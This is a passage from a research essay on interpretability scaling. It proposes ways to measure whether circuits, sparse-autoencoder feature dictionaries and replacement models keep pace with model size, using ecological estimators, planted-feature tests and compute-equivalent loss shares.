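A second series would use the same protocol on tasks that the smaller models in each family fail. It would include the smallest model that succeeds and at least three larger ones. If large models build new skills mostly from familiar parts, the new circuits should be about as large as those for easy tasks, and *g* should be about the same. If the new skills depend on many more mechanisms, the circuits should be larger from the start, and they may grow faster.

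The closest existing work is on language models that grade text. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in five models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, for five grading tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are or how many stars a review deserves. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference between the ratings for a normal and an altered prompt.

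The explanation for Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges on RewardBench, which tests judgments about the quality of chatbot answers. That favors a forecast of slow growth, because grading an answer is a much richer task than copying a word. But in Gemma-3-12B, the same method recovered almost nothing on RewardBench. A curve through these two models would fall steeply, and the fall would reflect where the method works more than how the models grade.

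The counts are also small because of how the test works. Both prompts ask for a rating in the same format, so any computation the model does equally for both stays active during the test but isn't counted as part of the circuit. The 200 edges therefore explain why one text gets a higher rating than another, but not how the model reads the text or understands the instruction.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports less hopeful results. On WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word refers to, the circuit had 4,521 edges in GPT-2 Large, 7,834 in Pythia-2.8B and 9,123 in Llama-7B. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the counts for the same models were 8,912, 14,234 and 18,456. On both tasks, the edge count roughly doubles from GPT-2 Large to Llama-7B while model size grows about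 ninefold, which suggests a *g* of about 0.3.

The share of behaviour that the circuits preserved fell at the same time, from 86% to 81% on WinoGrande and from 79% to 74% on HellaSwag. Holding that share constant would make the growth in circuit size steeper by an unknown amount. Each point also comes from a different model family, so these figures are weak evidence for a forecast.

Hard tasks are also difficult to measure because circuit searches need pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and a short answer to score. Such pairs are easy to write for IOI, but not for finding a bug in a large program. Larger models also usually do hard tasks better, so researchers would have to compare models at matched accuracy. Otherwise, the curve would mix growth in the circuit with growth in skill. Open models are enough for studying abilities that appear at a few billion or a few hundred billion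 weights. For abilities that exist only in the best closed models, the developer would have to do the work or give outsiders access.

### Counting new parts as behaviours accumulate

Even if *g* were 0 for single circuits, the size of their union would still be unknown. Ecologists face a similar problem when they use samples from a forest to estimate how many species live there. They plot the number of species found against the number of samples taken. The curve flattens when most new samples contain only species already found, so a curve that keeps rising means that many are still missing.

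Researchers could adapt ecologists' species-accumulation curves to language models by treating each behaviour as a sample and each component as a species. They would draw behaviours at random, for example by picking tokens from ordinary text and finding the circuit behind each prediction. They would then plot the total number of distinct components found as circuits are added, for small and large models from the same family. If whole-model explanations grow slowly with model size, the curves should flatten early and at similar heights. If they grow fast, the larger model's curve should keep climbing after the smaller one's has flattened.

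The data for one such curve may already exist. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on correcting facts stored in models, found 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large and compared all 19,900 pairs. The circuits shared far more components than random sets of the same size would. Anyone with the 200 circuits could combine them one at a time and plot the combined size after each addition.

The shape of the curve would depend largely on whether circuits are measured in heads and MLPs or in neurons. The task circuits that Li and Subramani found share so many heads and MLPs that a curve counting those would go flat after a few tasks, whatever the model was doing inside them. In the Gemma-2 models, for example, Boolean logic and IOI had identical circuits. The circuits share few neurons, so a curve counting neurons would still be climbing steeply. It would be best to plot both curves and check whether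 a shared part does the same job in each task.

Extrapolating the curve to a whole model is much less reliable than comparing two curves. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) notes that extending such curves seems to give good estimates of the number of species, but that nobody has justified this theoretically. A classical alternative is the Good–Turing estimator, which grew out of code-breaking in the Second World War. *UCS* (2026), a paper on choosing examples for prompts, gives it as

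new types = *t* × *f*₁ − *t*² × *f*₂ + *t*³ × *f*₃ − …

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, *f*₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and *t* is the number of further samples divided by the number already taken.

Suppose 200 circuits contain 5,000 edges that appear once, 2,000 that appear twice, 1,000 that appear three times and none that appear more often. For another 200 circuits, *t* is 1, and the formula predicts 5,000 − 2,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 new edges. For another 1,000 circuits, *t* is 5, and it predicts 25,000 − 50,000 + 125,000 = 100,000. That can't be right, because 1,000 circuits averaging 60 edges each, as these do, would contain at most 60,000. *UCS* smooths the formula to reduce such swings, but going from 200 behaviours to 100,000 would mean a *t* of 499.

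This test needs only open-weight models and many circuit searches. Someone studying a deployed product would also want to sample behaviours from its users' requests, and only the developer has those records.

### Planting features and counting the missing ones

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the number of features in the model is unknown, so dictionaries have the same problem of unseen species.

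One way to estimate the number is to train two dictionaries independently and measure how much they overlap. Biologists estimate how many fish a lake holds in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. If the catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish and *m* are in both, the lake holds about *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and on average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Putting these numbers into the fish formula gives 16,384 / 0.75, or about 21,800 features.

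That estimate should count as a minimum at best. The formula assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, but SAEs learn common features first. If a billion features are too rare for either dictionary to learn, they won't affect the overlap, so two dictionaries could agree perfectly and still miss nearly all the features.

Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't always mean that features are missing, either. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up reappeared in almost no other run. But each run's set of these latents covered much the same region of activation space. To see how that could happen, the researchers planted 100 features in artificial data and placed 20 of them in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but divided it up differently each time.

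Overlap can also be low because of a few enormous activations rather than the features themselves. In some models, these activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, and each SAE run rebuilds that direction from different latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that two runs shared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. If the whole dictionary behaved like those 50 latents, the fish formula's estimate would fall from as much as 25 times the dictionary's size to at most 1.4 times.

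The same direction can distort reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan describe a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

The best recent evidence for a manageable list of features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They prove that if a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, then under certain conditions a dictionary that is too small will recover the most common ones, and a larger dictionary will recover more of the same set. In their experiments, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. Some broad features that disappeared in larger dictionaries came back in even larger ones, as the theory predicts.

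This counts against the worry that larger dictionaries only cut the same features into smaller pieces. But the theory doesn't give the length of the list, and the largest Claude dictionary had about 260 times as many latents as the largest in Peng and colleagues' study. The result also may not carry over to models that write, because they tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

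Researchers could test whether complete lists of a model's features are feasible by planting a known number of features. They could train a language model on text that mentions thousands of invented towns, people and rules at different frequencies, and confirm that the model has learned them. A second team, not told what was planted, would then train dictionaries and look for the planted items. If complete lists are feasible, the share recovered should approach 100% at practical dictionary sizes, including for rare items and secret triggers. If they aren't, larger dictionaries will keep improving reconstruction but still miss most of the rare items.

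The planted set should include multidimensional features, such as an invented calendar whose 24 months form a circle. Researchers could then count how many latents represent the calendar. This count would show whether latents accumulate on one manifold, as they can in the model by Michaud and colleagues, and the scaling curve can't show that. In the safe case, the number should level off after a few latents, and in the harmful case it should keep rising as the dictionary grows.

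So far, researchers have mostly planted features in artificial activations, and SAEs often recover them poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in an easy version of the test, but only the most common ones in a version where features varied. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs recovered all 256 planted features. In one part of the experiment, an average of 23 features had a close match at the best of five sparsity settings.

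Such failures may come partly from how the researchers generated the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is designed to make artificial data more realistic, and one of its measures is the share of latents that track distinct features. The manifold model predicts that this share will collapse in the harmful case.

Researchers can train the same dictionary twice and compare the results using only an open-weight model. They can also plant features in such a model through extra training, although a model may store late additions differently from what it learned at the start. They would need the developer's help to plant features in a frontier model from the start of training, or to find out how often its natural features appeared in training.

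### One scale for replacement models

The last measurement would test whether the explained part of a model grows as fast as the model itself. Researchers would replace the same internals with dictionaries in every model of a family, run the modified models on the same text, and convert each rise in loss into the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model. They would have to announce beforehand how dictionary size will grow with model size, and ideally report results for both a fixed number of latents and a fixed number per neuron. The share should hold steady or rise with model size if the explained part grows as fast as the model, and fall if dictionaries miss more of larger models.

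The conversion needs a curve of loss against compute, usually *L* = *E* + *K* × *C*^−γ, where *C* is compute and *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The share is then

((*L*_intact − *E*) / (*L*_replaced − *E*))^(1/γ)

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of conversion to measure the harm from repeated training text. Increases in loss of just 2% to 4% were as bad as training with 19% to 33% less compute. The paper also shows how fragile the method can be, because it fitted three constants, *E*, *K* and γ, to six training runs, which is barely enough to determine them.

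The choice of curve hardly matters for good replacements. For example, a model with a loss of 2.00 might lie on a curve with *E* = 1.7 and γ = 0.15 or on one with *E* = 1.5 and γ = 0.09. The two curves are equally steep at that point. If the replacement has a loss of 2.06, they give shares of 30% and 28%. If it has a loss of 3.00, they give 0.006% and 0.0005%, which differ by a factor of eleven. Replacing all the MLPs at once does much more damage than replacing one layer, so the estimates are likely to be least certain where the test covers most of the model.

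Shabalin and Piotrowski's scores for whole replacement models are a start, but they are in KL divergence and would need to be converted to compute. The Pythia models would suit this conversion because they share their training text and their sizes are public, so outsiders could fit the loss curve themselves. For frontier models, only the developer has the weights and the loss curve, and OpenAI's 10% figure for GPT-4 is still a single data point.
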